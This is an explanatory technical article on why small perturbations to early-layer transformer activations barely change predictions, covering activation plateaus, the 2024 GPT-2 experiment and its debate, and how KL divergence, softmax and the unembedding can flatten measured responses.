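# Why small perturbations in early transformer layers are damped before reaching the output

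## How a transformer carries a perturbation and how its effect is measured

A language model predicts the next word of a text by passing vectors of numbers through a stack of layers. Researchers can pause this computation at an early layer, alter one of the vectors slightly, and then let the model continue. In many models, the prediction barely changes as the alteration grows, until at a certain size it shifts abruptly. The range of alterations that have little effect is called an *activation plateau*, and the narrow range over which the prediction changes sharply is the plateau's boundary. Several different mechanisms could produce this pattern, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the model computes and what the experiments measure.

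### The path of one token

A transformer language model first splits its prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, called the token's embedding. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "The house at the end of the street was very" with Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model whose embeddings have 896 entries each.

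The vector for "very" then passes through 24 blocks, each consisting of an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. Each layer computes an output of the same width as the vector and adds it to the vector, so the vector at any depth is the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers affect one another only through what they add to it. The value of the stream at one token and one layer is called an *activation*.

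Attention moves information between tokens. For "very", it computes weights over that token and the ones before it, then adds a weighted mixture of information from their residual streams to the vector at "very". This is how that vector comes to contain information about a house and a street. The MLP layer processes each token separately. It expands the 896 numbers to 4,864, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back to 896. The function is close to zero for negative inputs and close to a straight line for large positive ones, so each of the 4,864 units, or neurons, has something like a threshold.

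Both kinds of layer work from a normalised copy of the stream. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation; Qwen2 uses a simpler variant, RMSNorm, which rescales without centring. The stream itself keeps whatever length it has. After the last block the model normalises once more, and a matrix called the unembedding turns the result into one score, or logit, for each of the 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this read-out as $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L))$, where $h_L$ is the final activation, LN is the normalisation and $W_U$ is the unembedding. Softmax converts the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

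$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For the example prompt the most probable next token is "quiet".

### What the skip connection does to a perturbation

Counting attention and MLP layers alike as layers, one step of the computation is

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(\mathrm{norm}(x_l))$$

where $x_l$ is the activation and $f_l$ is whatever the layer computes. *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025) sets out the same form, with the normalisation inside each branch and the sum outside it. The bare $x_l$ on the right is the skip connection. Now add a perturbation $\delta_l$ to $x_l$ and subtract the unperturbed run from the perturbed one:

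$$\delta_{l+1} = \delta_l + \big[f_l(\mathrm{norm}(x_l+\delta_l)) - f_l(\mathrm{norm}(x_l))\big]$$

Depth alone does not damp a perturbation. If no later layer reacted to the change, the bracket would be zero at every step, and the perturbation would reach the last layer with its original size and direction. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues similarly note that information in general persists in the residual stream unless another layer deletes it.

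For a very small perturbation the bracket is approximately $J_l\delta_l$, where the Jacobian $J_l$ is the matrix of derivatives of the layer's output with respect to its input. *Chaos in reason* (2026) gives the resulting length:

$$\|\delta_l + J_l\delta_l\|^2 = \|\delta_l\|^2 + \|J_l\delta_l\|^2 + 2\,\delta_l^{\top} J_l\,\delta_l$$

The first two terms cannot be negative, so the perturbation shrinks only if the third is negative and outweighs the second. This requires the layer's output to change in a direction that points partly against the perturbation. If the layer's output does not change, the perturbation stays the same. A flat output curve therefore has at least two possible explanations. Later layers may be cancelling the perturbation, or they may be leaving it unchanged while the rest of the stream grows, so that it has little effect after the final normalisation.

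*What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (2026) notes that later layers can amplify, suppress, rotate or cancel a perturbation. The architecture alone does not determine which of these happens. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found that some MLP neurons have an output direction nearly opposite to the direction they respond to, which they suggested might be a sign that these neurons delete information.

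An experiment can measure how much of an early change reaches the output without the late layers responding to it. *Beyond Importance* (2026) swapped information between prompts at an early component, then held the late attention and MLP layers to their outputs from the unaltered run so that they could not respond to the swap. This removed about 82 per cent of the disturbance at the output, measured as squared error (95% interval 77 to 86, over 500 pairs of prompts), so most of the early change's effect came through the late layers' response. However, the swaps exchanged meaningful content between factual prompts, and a small random perturbation may behave differently.

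### Writing a perturbation into the model

All of these experiments use activation patching, for which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) wrote a practical guide, *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Ordinarily, the experimenter runs the model on one prompt, say "The Louvre is in", and saves the activations. The experimenter then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrites the activation at a chosen point with the saved one and lets the model continue. The logits for "Paris" and "Rome" then show how much that activation mattered.

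A perturbation experiment replaces an activation with an altered version of itself. Janiak and colleagues express this as a function $F_p(X)$, which runs the model on prompt $p$, replaces the activation after the first layer at the last token with the vector $X$, and returns the activation after the last layer. Using the last token keeps the analysis simple because tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens. The change therefore cannot reach any other token's residual stream, and one vector per layer contains the whole response.

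There are two common ways to alter the vector. The simpler is to replace the activation $a$ with $a + \alpha d$, where $d$ is a direction and $\alpha$ a size. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, scaled $d$ to the length of $a$ and varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Interpolation between two prompts is the special case in which $d$ is the difference between their activations. Addition usually changes the vector's length as well as its direction, and the effects of these two changes are hard to separate. Lengthening the vector without changing its direction leaves the next layer's normalised input the same, but makes that layer's output smaller relative to the vector it is added to.

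Rotation avoids this. The experimenter turns the activation towards $d$ by an angle $\theta$ and keeps its length constant. In the form that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) use in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*,

$$a(\theta) = \cos(\theta)\,a + \sin(\theta)\,\|a\|\,\frac{d_\perp}{\|d_\perp\|}, \qquad d_\perp = d - \frac{a\cdot d}{\|a\|^2}\,a$$

Here $d_\perp$ is the part of $d$ perpendicular to $a$. A rotation of 0° leaves the activation unchanged, one of 90° makes it perpendicular to $a$, and one of 180° turns it into $-a$. The straight-line distance moved is $2\|a\|\sin(\theta/2)$, so a rotation of 10° moves the vector by 17 per cent of its length and one of 40° by 68 per cent. Perturbations described as "small" in this literature can be much larger than the infinitesimal changes that a Jacobian describes.

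A perturbation's effect depends on its direction as well as its size, and the usual explanation relies on *features*. These are properties of the input, such as being written in French, that researchers assume a model represents as directions in activation space. On this assumption, an activation is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small trained networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. This is possible because a space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, each active feature produces a faint spurious signal along the others, called interference. In language models the evidence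 for superposition is mostly indirect, and much of it comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Those directions are only candidates for the model's features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, cite a result in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

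### Measuring the response

At the output, the usual measure is the KL divergence between the model's predictions without and with the perturbation. If these give token $i$ the probabilities $p_i$ and $q_i$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

KL divergence is zero when the original and perturbed output distributions agree. It covers the whole vocabulary, so it suits experiments with no particular right answer. For small changes in the logits, it grows with the square of the change, so its plot against perturbation size starts flat whether or not the layers damp the perturbation. Probabilities can also distort the effect. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on its starting probability. When measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda put most trust in the difference between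 two logits, which is close to a linear function of the residual stream.

Other measures compare activations inside the model. The L2 distance $\|y' - y\|$ is the length of the difference between the perturbed activation $y'$ and the unperturbed one $y$ at a late layer. It is measured before the unembedding and softmax, so neither can flatten it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measure it at the second-to-last layer because the last is known to behave atypically. The drawback of L2 distance is that it counts every change equally, including changes that hardly affect the prediction. Cosine distance, $1 - \frac{y\cdot y'}{\|y\|\,\|y'\|}$, depends only on the angle between the two activations and ignores their lengths.

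The cosine distance between the perturbed and normal residual streams can fall from layer to layer even if the model corrects nothing, because the stream tends to grow as layers add to it, and a difference of fixed size then makes a smaller angle. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) followed an injected vector through the later layers of a model and found that the cosine similarity between the two streams climbed back towards 1. It also found that the projection of their difference onto the injected direction decayed roughly exponentially. The decay in the projection is stronger evidence of correction because the projection isn't divided by the length of the stream. However, the projection would also shrink if the perturbation had turned into other directions instead of disappearing.

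Experiments that interpolate between two prompts often report a relative distance. Let $A$ and $B$ be the outputs, or late activations, for the two original prompts, and $x$ the one for a point in between:

$$d = \frac{\|x-A\|}{\|x-A\|+\|x-B\|}$$

This is 0 at $A$ and 1 at $B$. If everything after the perturbed layer were linear, a point 30 per cent of the way along a straight line between the two activations would give $d = 0.3$, and the whole curve would be a diagonal. Janiak and colleagues use a simpler ratio, the distance from $A$ divided by the full distance from $A$ to $B$, which would give the same diagonal. When they moved from "The house at the end of the street was very" to the same sentence ending in "in", the curve stayed flat, jumped, and went flat again. The difference between the two prompts' top logits followed a similar curve. For another sentence, ending in either "a cloud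 of mist" or "a cloud of dust", the curve was nearly straight. Neither ratio measures the absolute size of the change, because every pair of prompts ends at 1, however close its two outputs are. Under the two-sided formula, a point far from both $A$ and $B$ can also score 0.5, as the midpoint does.

### Three meanings of "damped"

Some claims that a model damps a perturbation mean only that the response is small in absolute size. Heimersheim and Mendel use such a test when they measure a plateau by the rotation needed to reach a KL divergence of 0.5. A fixed threshold is easy to apply but works poorly across different directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first tried one threshold for all directions and abandoned it, because under KL divergence the most responsive directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive. Some directions never reached the threshold,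 while others crossed it almost at once.

"Damped" can also mean that the response is less than proportional to the perturbation. For example, moving a tenth of the way from one prompt to the other produces much less than a tenth of the final change. The flat stretches in the curves of Janiak and colleagues show this kind of damping. The final change may still be large.

In its third use, "damped" means that the response is smaller than in some comparison case. Heimersheim and Mendel applied the same random perturbations to activations that GPT-2 small had computed from real text and to artificial ones drawn at random with the same mean and covariance. The KL divergence hardly changed around the real activations until the rotation reached about 40°, but it rose from the start around the artificial ones. Such results depend on the choice of comparison. An earlier report had found that the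 errors SAEs make in reconstructing activations change the model's output abnormally strongly. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) compared these errors with a better-matched set of random directions and found that their effect was no longer abnormal.

A claim about damping has to specify whether the response grows less than proportionally with the perturbation or is smaller than the response around an artificial activation, because either can occur without the other. In an invented example, rotations of 20°, 40° and 80° move a late activation by 5, 10 and 20 units when they start from a real activation, and by 50, 100 and 200 when they start from a random vector. The response around the real activation is a tenth of the response around the random vector, but it is strictly proportional to the angle, so there is no plateau. If instead both curves begin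 flat and then rise together, each response is less than proportional at small angles, but the real activation has no advantage over the random one. The square law of KL divergence could produce this second pattern on its own. It could not by itself make the curve flatter around real activations than around artificial ones, since the same formula applies to both.

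## The 2024 GPT-2 experiment and the explanations it prompted

The comparison between real and artificial activations comes from an interim report that Heimersheim and Mendel posted on the AI Alignment Forum in July 2024. Heimersheim ran the experiments at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, with advice from Mendel. They were testing a theoretical prediction that models which use superposition must suppress interference, and should therefore tolerate small perturbations. GPT-2 small did tolerate them, but it was less clear whether superposition contributed, and a discussion in the post's comments produced a list of other possible explanations.

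### How the experiment worked

GPT-2 small has 12 blocks and a residual stream of 768 entries per token. Heimersheim gave it ten-token snippets from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and perturbed the activation at the last token only. He applied the perturbation before block 1, which is the second block because numbering starts at 0, so eleven of the twelve blocks processed the altered vector. He measured the response as the KL divergence between the original and perturbed predictions. He also measured the L2 distance and cosine similarity between late activations, taken either after the last block or after the final layer normalisation.

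Each trial in the plateau test moved a starting activation, or base, in a chosen direction. The test compared real bases, which GPT-2 small computed from OpenWebText snippets, with random bases, which were sampled from a multivariate normal distribution (the many-dimensional version of the bell curve). For both kinds, the direction pointed from the base $a$ towards a separate random vector $t$, so that $d = t - a$.

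Heimersheim moved the base in a straight line in some trials and rotated it by up to 180° at constant length in others. Moving in a straight line along $t - a$ also subtracts some of the original activation, which Lee and Heimersheim later identified as a flaw in a companion comparison of directions. The subtraction doesn't affect rotations, because the rotation formula uses only the part of $d$ perpendicular to $a$, which is the same for $t - a$ as for $t$.

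### Why the random vectors had to resemble real ones

GPT-2 small could respond differently around a random vector for uninteresting reasons, such as the vector being far too long or pointing somewhere no activation ever points. To rule out the simplest of these, Heimersheim gave the random vectors the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of real activations:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma)$$

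The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ determines how widely activations spread in each direction, with variance $u^{\top}\Sigma u$ along a unit vector $u$. Random vectors from this distribution have the same mean as the real activations and the same variance along any given direction, so their average squared length, $\|\mu\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$, is also the same. Individual lengths still vary, because Heimersheim did not fix them.

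Isotropic vectors, for which every direction is equally likely, would have been a simpler choice, but they are unlike real activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024), which adapted the same set-up, reports that activations at this point in GPT-2 small have a length of about 56, and that the base and the vector it moved towards were on average about 40 apart. Two vectors of length 56 that lie 40 apart form an angle of only 42°, so activations from unrelated texts have a large component in common. A vector of the same length drawn isotropically around the origin would be nearly perpendicular to all of them and about 79 away. If the model behaved oddly there, it might be entirely because the vector lacked this common component.

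Isotropic directions are a poor choice for a related reason: they do not reflect that real activations vary much more along some directions than others. Heimersheim and Mendel found that GPT-2 small is much less sensitive to isotropic directions than to covariance-matched ones. Lee and Heimersheim found the same ordering at layer 6, averaged over about two million tokens. An experimenter who used only isotropic perturbations would therefore overestimate how much perturbation the model tolerates.

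Real and random base activations can still differ when their mean and covariance match. A normal distribution forms a single smooth cloud, but Lee and Heimersheim think real activations are probably more clustered. If so, a random vector may fall between clusters, in a region that activations from text don't occupy. The comparison can show that something beyond mean and covariance makes real activations more robust, but it cannot identify what.

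### Forty degrees

Rotating real activations produced a plateau in KL divergence up to about 40°, but rotating random activations did not. Straight-line perturbations showed the same difference. Heimersheim and Mendel also plotted KL divergence across the plane through three real activations and found a plateau around each, though they used this plot only for intuition because its values were normalised incorrectly.

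Rotating a vector of length 56 by 40°, the width of the plateau, moves it about 38. Heimersheim and Mendel put the typical distance between two activations at about 50, so the prediction changes little until the perturbation is comparable to the gap between two unrelated texts. Giglemiani and colleagues found a plateau of similar width when they moved in a straight line from a real activation to a random one. The KL divergence rose most steeply 72 per cent of the way along, on average. For comparison, 40° is three quarters of the 53° angle between two vectors of length 56 that lie 50 apart.

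The 40° figure comes from inspecting curves for individual inputs and has no error bar. Giglemiani and colleagues perturbed 1,000 real and 1,000 random activations in steps of 0.5 and recorded the perturbation size at which the L2 distance after the last block passed 20. Real activations generally needed a larger perturbation than random ones, so the contrast does not depend on a few chosen inputs or on KL divergence.

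Before the steep increase, where the KL curves look flat, their L2 curves rose linearly, with a slope that varied from case to case. The late activation therefore starts to change as soon as the perturbation grows from zero. Part of the flatness in the KL plots arises because KL divergence scales roughly with the square of a small change in the output distribution.

A more recent comparison suggests that the contrast between real and random activations takes a different form in larger models. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) rotated activations in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B and measured how far the output of a stretch of layers moved per degree. One of their controls was random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Over a single layer, real and random activations did not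 differ significantly. Over several layers, both still lay in regions where the output moved slowly, but rotating from one real activation to another crossed a zone of fast movement, while rotating between two random activations generally did not. This barrier was higher for the real pair in 94 to 98 per cent of comparisons with random pairs, depending on the model.

In these models, then, not every perturbation of a random activation has a large effect, although the GPT-2 curves might suggest otherwise. The two results do not contradict each other, because Finlayson and colleagues tested short stretches of layers, while the GPT-2 experiment covered almost the whole model. Both are consistent with a difference that builds up over several layers.

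### Chan's objection

Heimersheim and Mendel warned that their results might have trivial explanations and asked readers to suggest some. They wrote that the plateau results "really just say 'GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution'", where "off distribution" refers to activations unlike those that ordinary text produces. On this reading, the results' agreement with a prediction about superposition was weak evidence for the theory.

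Lawrence Chan, who had written the theoretical paper behind the prediction with Mendel and others, replied in a comment on the post. He argued that the results should hold, with or without superposition, for any model that meets two conditions. First, the model behaves correctly on familiar inputs, and correct behaviour does not depend on many small details of the input. Second, the model encodes information along particular directions and reads it off along those directions.

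Chan explained the plateaus as a consequence of correct behaviour. He considered a question from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, preceded by five worked examples. Replacing these with five others changes the activations somewhat, but the right answer stays the same. A model that answers correctly in both cases must produce similar logits from slightly different activations. The same applies to any familiar input, since each has many close variants that should produce nearly the same output. Training imposes no such requirement around an activation that no text produces, so there is no reason to expect a plateau there.

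Perturbations differ in their effects because the model reads information along particular directions. In 768 dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a component of only $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$ along any given direction. An isotropic perturbation of length 38 would therefore change what the model reads along that direction by about 1.4, while one aimed straight along it would change the reading by the full 38. This argument does not depend on the base activation. It can explain why some directions matter more than others, but only correct behaviour explains the contrast between real and random bases.

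Correct behaviour does not fully explain the experiment, though. Different worked examples shift an activation in directions that real text produces. A random vector need not lie in any such direction, and rotating an activation 40° towards a random vector is a large change. Chan's premise therefore accounts for the observed plateau only if the robustness a model learns against natural variation extends to perturbations that were absent from training. Many trained networks may have this property, but the premise does not guarantee it.

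Chan concluded that the results were mainly a sanity check of the measuring technique, and he did not think they favoured any particular theory of superposition. He hoped to see the technique applied to questions such as whether SAE features are correct.

### Heimersheim's reply

Heimersheim agreed that the experiment could not distinguish a model with superposition from one without it. He had assumed superposition and was interested in error correction. He also found Chan's point about correct behaviour reasonable and expected the same, but it did not explain how the model becomes insensitive to small perturbations. Stable outputs are something training should achieve, and several quite different computations could produce them.

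He then listed the computations he could think of, in his answer to Chan, from least to most probable.

The least probable explanation was that the perturbation changes the activations and the probabilities, but the top answer survives because it had a large lead. Heimersheim doubted that this applied to the KL divergence, which reflects changes in probability even when the top token stays the same. A calculation with two candidate tokens mostly supports him. If a perturbation reduces the gap between their logits from 3 to 1, the top token's probability falls from 95 to 73 per cent and the KL divergence is 0.17. Reducing the gap from 6 to 4 gives a KL divergence of only 0.011. A large lead can therefore keep the KL divergence small after a perturbation, but only when the model is almost certain of the next token.

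Another possible explanation was that the activations change but layer normalisation, the unembedding or softmax keeps the output probabilities from changing. Heimersheim thought this unlikely too, because the difference between real and random perturbations disappeared when he perturbed the twelfth layer instead of the second.

He thought it most likely that a perturbation in an early layer changes later layers less if the activation is in-distribution, meaning that ordinary text could produce it. The L2 measurements supported this, and he thought Chan meant the same thing. This did not explain how the later layers limit the change. He suggested thresholds as one possible mechanism, since a perturbation too small to push an MLP neuron past its threshold has almost no effect through that neuron.

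Heimersheim concluded that the results still required some form of error correction, though not necessarily the form that superposition theory predicts. Thresholds fit this description only loosely, because a neuron that stays off adds no error but does not remove the error already in the residual stream.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations can be tested because they place the damping at different points in the model. One test is to perturb just before the last block instead of just after the first. Rotating the activation is better here than moving it a fixed distance, because late activations tend to be longer and the same distance would be a smaller relative change. Another test is to measure the response in the residual stream instead of the logits. A third is to freeze an attention or MLP layer's output so that it cannot react to the perturbation, or to replace layer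 normalisation with a fixed linear operation.

| Explanation | Perturb just before the last block | Read the residual stream before the logits | Disable a component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large lead of the top token | The top token still survives | No plateau | Freezing attention or MLP layers makes little difference |
| Unembedding and softmax | The plateau remains | No plateau | Freezing attention or MLP layers makes little difference |
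| Final layer normalisation | The plateau remains | No plateau before the normalisation, a plateau after it | The plateau goes if a linear operation replaces the normalisation |
| Layer normalisation inside the blocks | The plateau weakens or vanishes | The plateau remains | The plateau goes if linear operations replace the normalisations |
| Thresholds in MLP layers | The plateau weakens or vanishes | The response is small at first, then rises steeply | The plateau goes if the MLP layers are frozen, but survives frozen attention |
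| Active correction by later layers | The plateau weakens or vanishes | The response is smaller than the perturbation itself | Freezing the correcting layers lets the perturbation through |

The predictions for frozen layers follow from the skip connection, which carries a perturbation past a frozen layer unchanged. If every remaining layer were frozen, a plot of L2 distance against perturbation length would be a straight line of slope one. Any plateau that remained in the KL divergence would have to come from the final normalisation, the unembedding or the softmax.

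That line of slope one also helps distinguish thresholds from active correction. Freezing alone may not do this, since MLP layers could be responsible for either. If thresholds merely keep neurons from reacting, a small perturbation should reach the last block with roughly its original length. A slope clearly below one would mean that later layers had cancelled part of it. The straight initial stretch that Giglemiani and colleagues found is compatible with both explanations, so its slope is more useful than its straightness for telling them apart.

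Several mechanisms may act together, and disabling one can change the activations that reach the others. In such cases, it is useful to check an explanation against the original experiment. It has to account for both the flat start of the curve and the greater robustness of real activations. Softmax could produce this difference in robustness only if the logits already differed, for example because real activations led to more confident predictions.

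Chan's correct-behaviour explanation has no row in the table because it does not include a location for the damping. It predicts that a model with random weights will show no special robustness around the activations that text produces, and that this robustness will grow as the model learns. Training could produce any of the mechanisms in the table, so evidence for one of them would not count against Chan's explanation.

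Two years later, the experiment's first author still considered the question open. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus may reflect learned robustness instead of error correction, and they add an explanation that was not raised in the 2024 exchange. Real activations may lie on or near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the residual stream, and later layers may return slightly displaced activations to it. Perturbations off the surface would then shrink, while perturbations along it would persist. This would be a kind of error correction, but it would not require features to have the same directions everywhere in activation space.

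## Whether logits and softmax hide the change

A perturbation could reach the last layer at full strength and still barely change the prediction, because the unembedding and softmax both lose information. In that case, we can't tell from a flat output curve whether the layers in between damped the perturbation. Heimersheim thought this unlikely in his reply to Chan, but the unembedding and softmax do account for some of what the KL plots show.

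That step is easy to analyse if the scale of the final layer normalisation stays fixed. Let $u$ be the normalised final activation, $W$ the unembedding matrix and $w_i$ the row of $W$ for token $i$. Up to constants, the logits are $z = Wu$, so a change $\delta u$ alters them by exactly $\delta z = W\,\delta u$.

### The logit gap

The logit gap is the difference between the highest logit and the second highest. Softmax keeps the logits in order, so the runner-up overtakes the leading token only when a perturbation closes the whole gap. A change $\delta u$ alters the gap by $(w_1 - w_2)\cdot\delta u$, where tokens 1 and 2 are the leader and the runner-up. The shortest change that brings them level therefore has length

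$$\frac{z_1 - z_2}{\|w_1 - w_2\|}$$

and points along $w_2 - w_1$. In any other direction the final state has to move further.

An experimenter who recorded only the top token would see no response and then a jump, even if every layer of the model were linear. A large gap between the top two logits can give the KL divergence a similar shape. Suppose two tokens start 6 logits apart and a growing perturbation closes the gap at a steady rate. The KL divergence is 0.04 when the gap has shrunk by 3, 0.68 when the tokens are level, and 3.0 when the former runner-up leads by 3. The curve is nearly flat at first, bends as the tokens approach a tie, and then climbs almost in a straight line, so it looks much like a plateau even though no layer has damped the perturbation.

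The effect occurs only when the model is nearly certain of the next token, and the short snippets in the GPT-2 experiment usually have several plausible continuations. If the logit gap caused the plateaus, they should also be widest where the model is most confident and nearly absent where the top two tokens have similar logits.

### Why a KL curve starts flat

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities as they were, because softmax multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. To see what remains, let $p_i$ be the original probabilities and $q_i$ the perturbed ones. Then

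$$q_i = \frac{p_i\,e^{\delta z_i}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{\delta z_j}}$$

Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives an exact formula:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \ln\sum_j p_j\,e^{\delta z_j} \;-\; \sum_i p_i\,\delta z_i$$

A constant $c$ added to every $\delta z_i$ raises both terms by $c$ and cancels. For small changes, $e^x \approx 1 + x + x^2/2$ and $\ln(1+y) \approx y - y^2/2$. Expanding the first term to second order in this way yields the mean of $\delta z$, which the second term removes, plus half its variance:

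$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) \approx \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_p(\delta z) = \tfrac12\sum_i p_i\,\big(\delta z_i - \overline{\delta z}\big)^2, \qquad \overline{\delta z} = \sum_j p_j\,\delta z_j$$

The subscript $p$ means that each token counts in proportion to its probability.

In a model with no damping, a perturbation of size $\alpha$ would change the logits by $\alpha v$ for some fixed vector $v$. The KL divergence between the original and perturbed outputs would then be about $\tfrac12\alpha^2\,\mathrm{Var}_p(v)$. Making the perturbation ten times smaller would make the KL divergence about a hundred times smaller, so a plot of KL divergence against $\alpha$ would start flat even though the logits change in proportion to $\alpha$.

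In an invented example, three tokens have logits of 4, 1 and 0, which softmax converts to probabilities of 93.6, 4.7 and 1.7 per cent. The perturbation lowers the first logit and raises the second by the same amount.

| Change in each of the two logits | Remaining gap | Top token's probability | ½ Var_p(δz) | Exact KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 92.5% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 91.2% | 0.004 | 0.004 |
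| 0.4 | 2.2 | 87.9% | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 77.7% | 0.061 | 0.098 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 48.0% | 0.215 | 0.502 |

Doubling the change from 0.2 to 0.4 multiplies the KL divergence by about 4.5. The factor exceeds four because the perturbation also makes the prediction less certain, which increases the variance. The top two tokens become equally likely at a KL divergence of almost exactly 0.5, the threshold that Heimersheim and Mendel used to measure the width of a plateau. On a plot scaled to show that value, the values in the first three rows would be hard to tell from zero.

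Plotting the square root of the KL divergence removes its quadratic shape near zero. In a model without damping, the new curve rises linearly from zero, so any remaining flat stretch needs another explanation.

The formula also shows that the same change in logits can give different KL divergences at two starting activations. With logits of 1, 1 and 0, lowering the first by 0.2 and raising the second by 0.2 gives a KL divergence of 0.017, about four times the value in the table. If GPT-2 small makes more confident predictions from real activations than from random ones, equal changes in the logits would give a smaller KL divergence around the real ones. A KL plot alone cannot rule out this possibility.

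Softmax's insensitivity to a constant added to every logit, by contrast, can hide very little. It removes only one number from each perturbation, the average change across the logits, and leaves every difference between tokens' logits intact.

### The Token Constraint Bound

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, proposed a measure of how much the final state can change before the model's leading prediction changes significantly. They call it the Token Constraint Bound and define it as

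$$\delta_{\mathrm{TCB}} = \frac{\epsilon}{\|J\|_F}, \qquad \|J\|_F^2 = \sum_i p_i^2\,\|w_i - \mu\|^2, \qquad \mu = \sum_j p_j w_j$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian of the probabilities with respect to the final state, $\|J\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and $\epsilon$ is the largest tolerated change in the probability vector. The bound is therefore an estimate based on the slope at the unperturbed state, and it does not locate the point at which another token becomes the most probable. Liu and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 1 throughout, which is very large for a linear estimate, since two probability vectors are at most $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ apart.

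As one token's probability approaches 1, the Jacobian approaches zero and the bound grows towards infinity. The leading token's term is small because $\mu$ is close to $w_1$, and the other terms are small because they contain squared probabilities close to zero. On one mathematics problem, Liu and colleagues report a bound of 8.2 for Llama-3.1-8B under a prompt with a logit gap of 3.25, and a bound of 49,450 under another with a gap of 11.29. A gap 3.5 times as large gave a bound about 6,000 times as large. The actual distance to a tie grows only in proportion to the gap, apart from differences in $\|w_1 - w_2\|$. The bound grows much faster because it is a linear estimate, which assumes that softmax stays as flat as it is near certainty.

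The bound can also be large when the model is uncertain. Across 360 prompts chosen to produce confident predictions, the bound had a correlation of 0.62 with the logit gap. Across 309 more varied prompts, that correlation was −0.40, and the bound instead had a correlation of 0.95 with how evenly the model spread its probability over tokens. When many tokens share the probability, each squared weight in the formula is small, so the probability vector moves little in absolute terms even if the leading token is only slightly more likely than the next.

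The bound quantifies how softmax and the unembedding can make probabilities insensitive to small changes in the final state. It covers only that state, so it cannot show whether a perturbation from an early layer keeps its original size until then.

### Directions the unembedding barely reads

A change in the final state can also fail to reach the logits. A singular value decomposition of $W$ sorts the directions of the final state by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. A step of length one along the $i$-th direction moves the logits by $\sigma_i$, the singular value for that direction, so the logits barely change if $\sigma_i$ is close to zero. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) concludes that a perturbation confined to such directions can be large inside the residual stream and still hardly alter the output.

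GPT-2 small has directions of this kind. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the last dozen or so of the unembedding matrix's 768 singular values drop sharply to near zero. They were studying entropy neurons, which are last-layer MLP neurons with large output weights but little direct effect on the logits. These neurons write almost exclusively along the directions with near-zero singular values.

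Stolfo and colleagues tested such neurons by replacing each neuron's value with its average and measuring the change in the model's loss. They then repeated the replacement while holding the scale of the final layer normalisation constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, holding the scale constant made the effect substantially smaller, in some cases a small fraction of the original. Writing along a direction to which the unembedding is weakly sensitive lengthens the final activation. The normalisation then shrinks all the logits together, which makes the model less confident. A change with little direct effect through the unembedding can therefore still alter the prediction.

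These twelve directions are also too few to contain much of a typical random perturbation. A perturbation with no preferred direction has on average 12/768, or 1.6 per cent, of its squared length in them. Later layers could turn more of it towards these directions, but the damping would then depend on those layers as well as the unembedding.

*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) tests whether changes to the final state along weakly read directions are harmless, using ten models with up to 8 billion parameters from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. For each of 1,024 web documents, Xu took the part of the final state that lies in the 5 per cent of directions with the smallest singular values and replaced it with its average over other documents. For comparison, Xu made changes of the same length in random subspaces.

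The changes along the weak directions moved the logits less than the random changes did, as their singular values imply. On average, however, they changed the predicted probabilities several times as much. The variance formula explains how this can happen, because it can also be written as a sum over pairs of tokens:

$$\mathrm{Var}_p(\delta z) = \sum_{i<j} p_i\,p_j\,(\delta z_i - \delta z_j)^2$$

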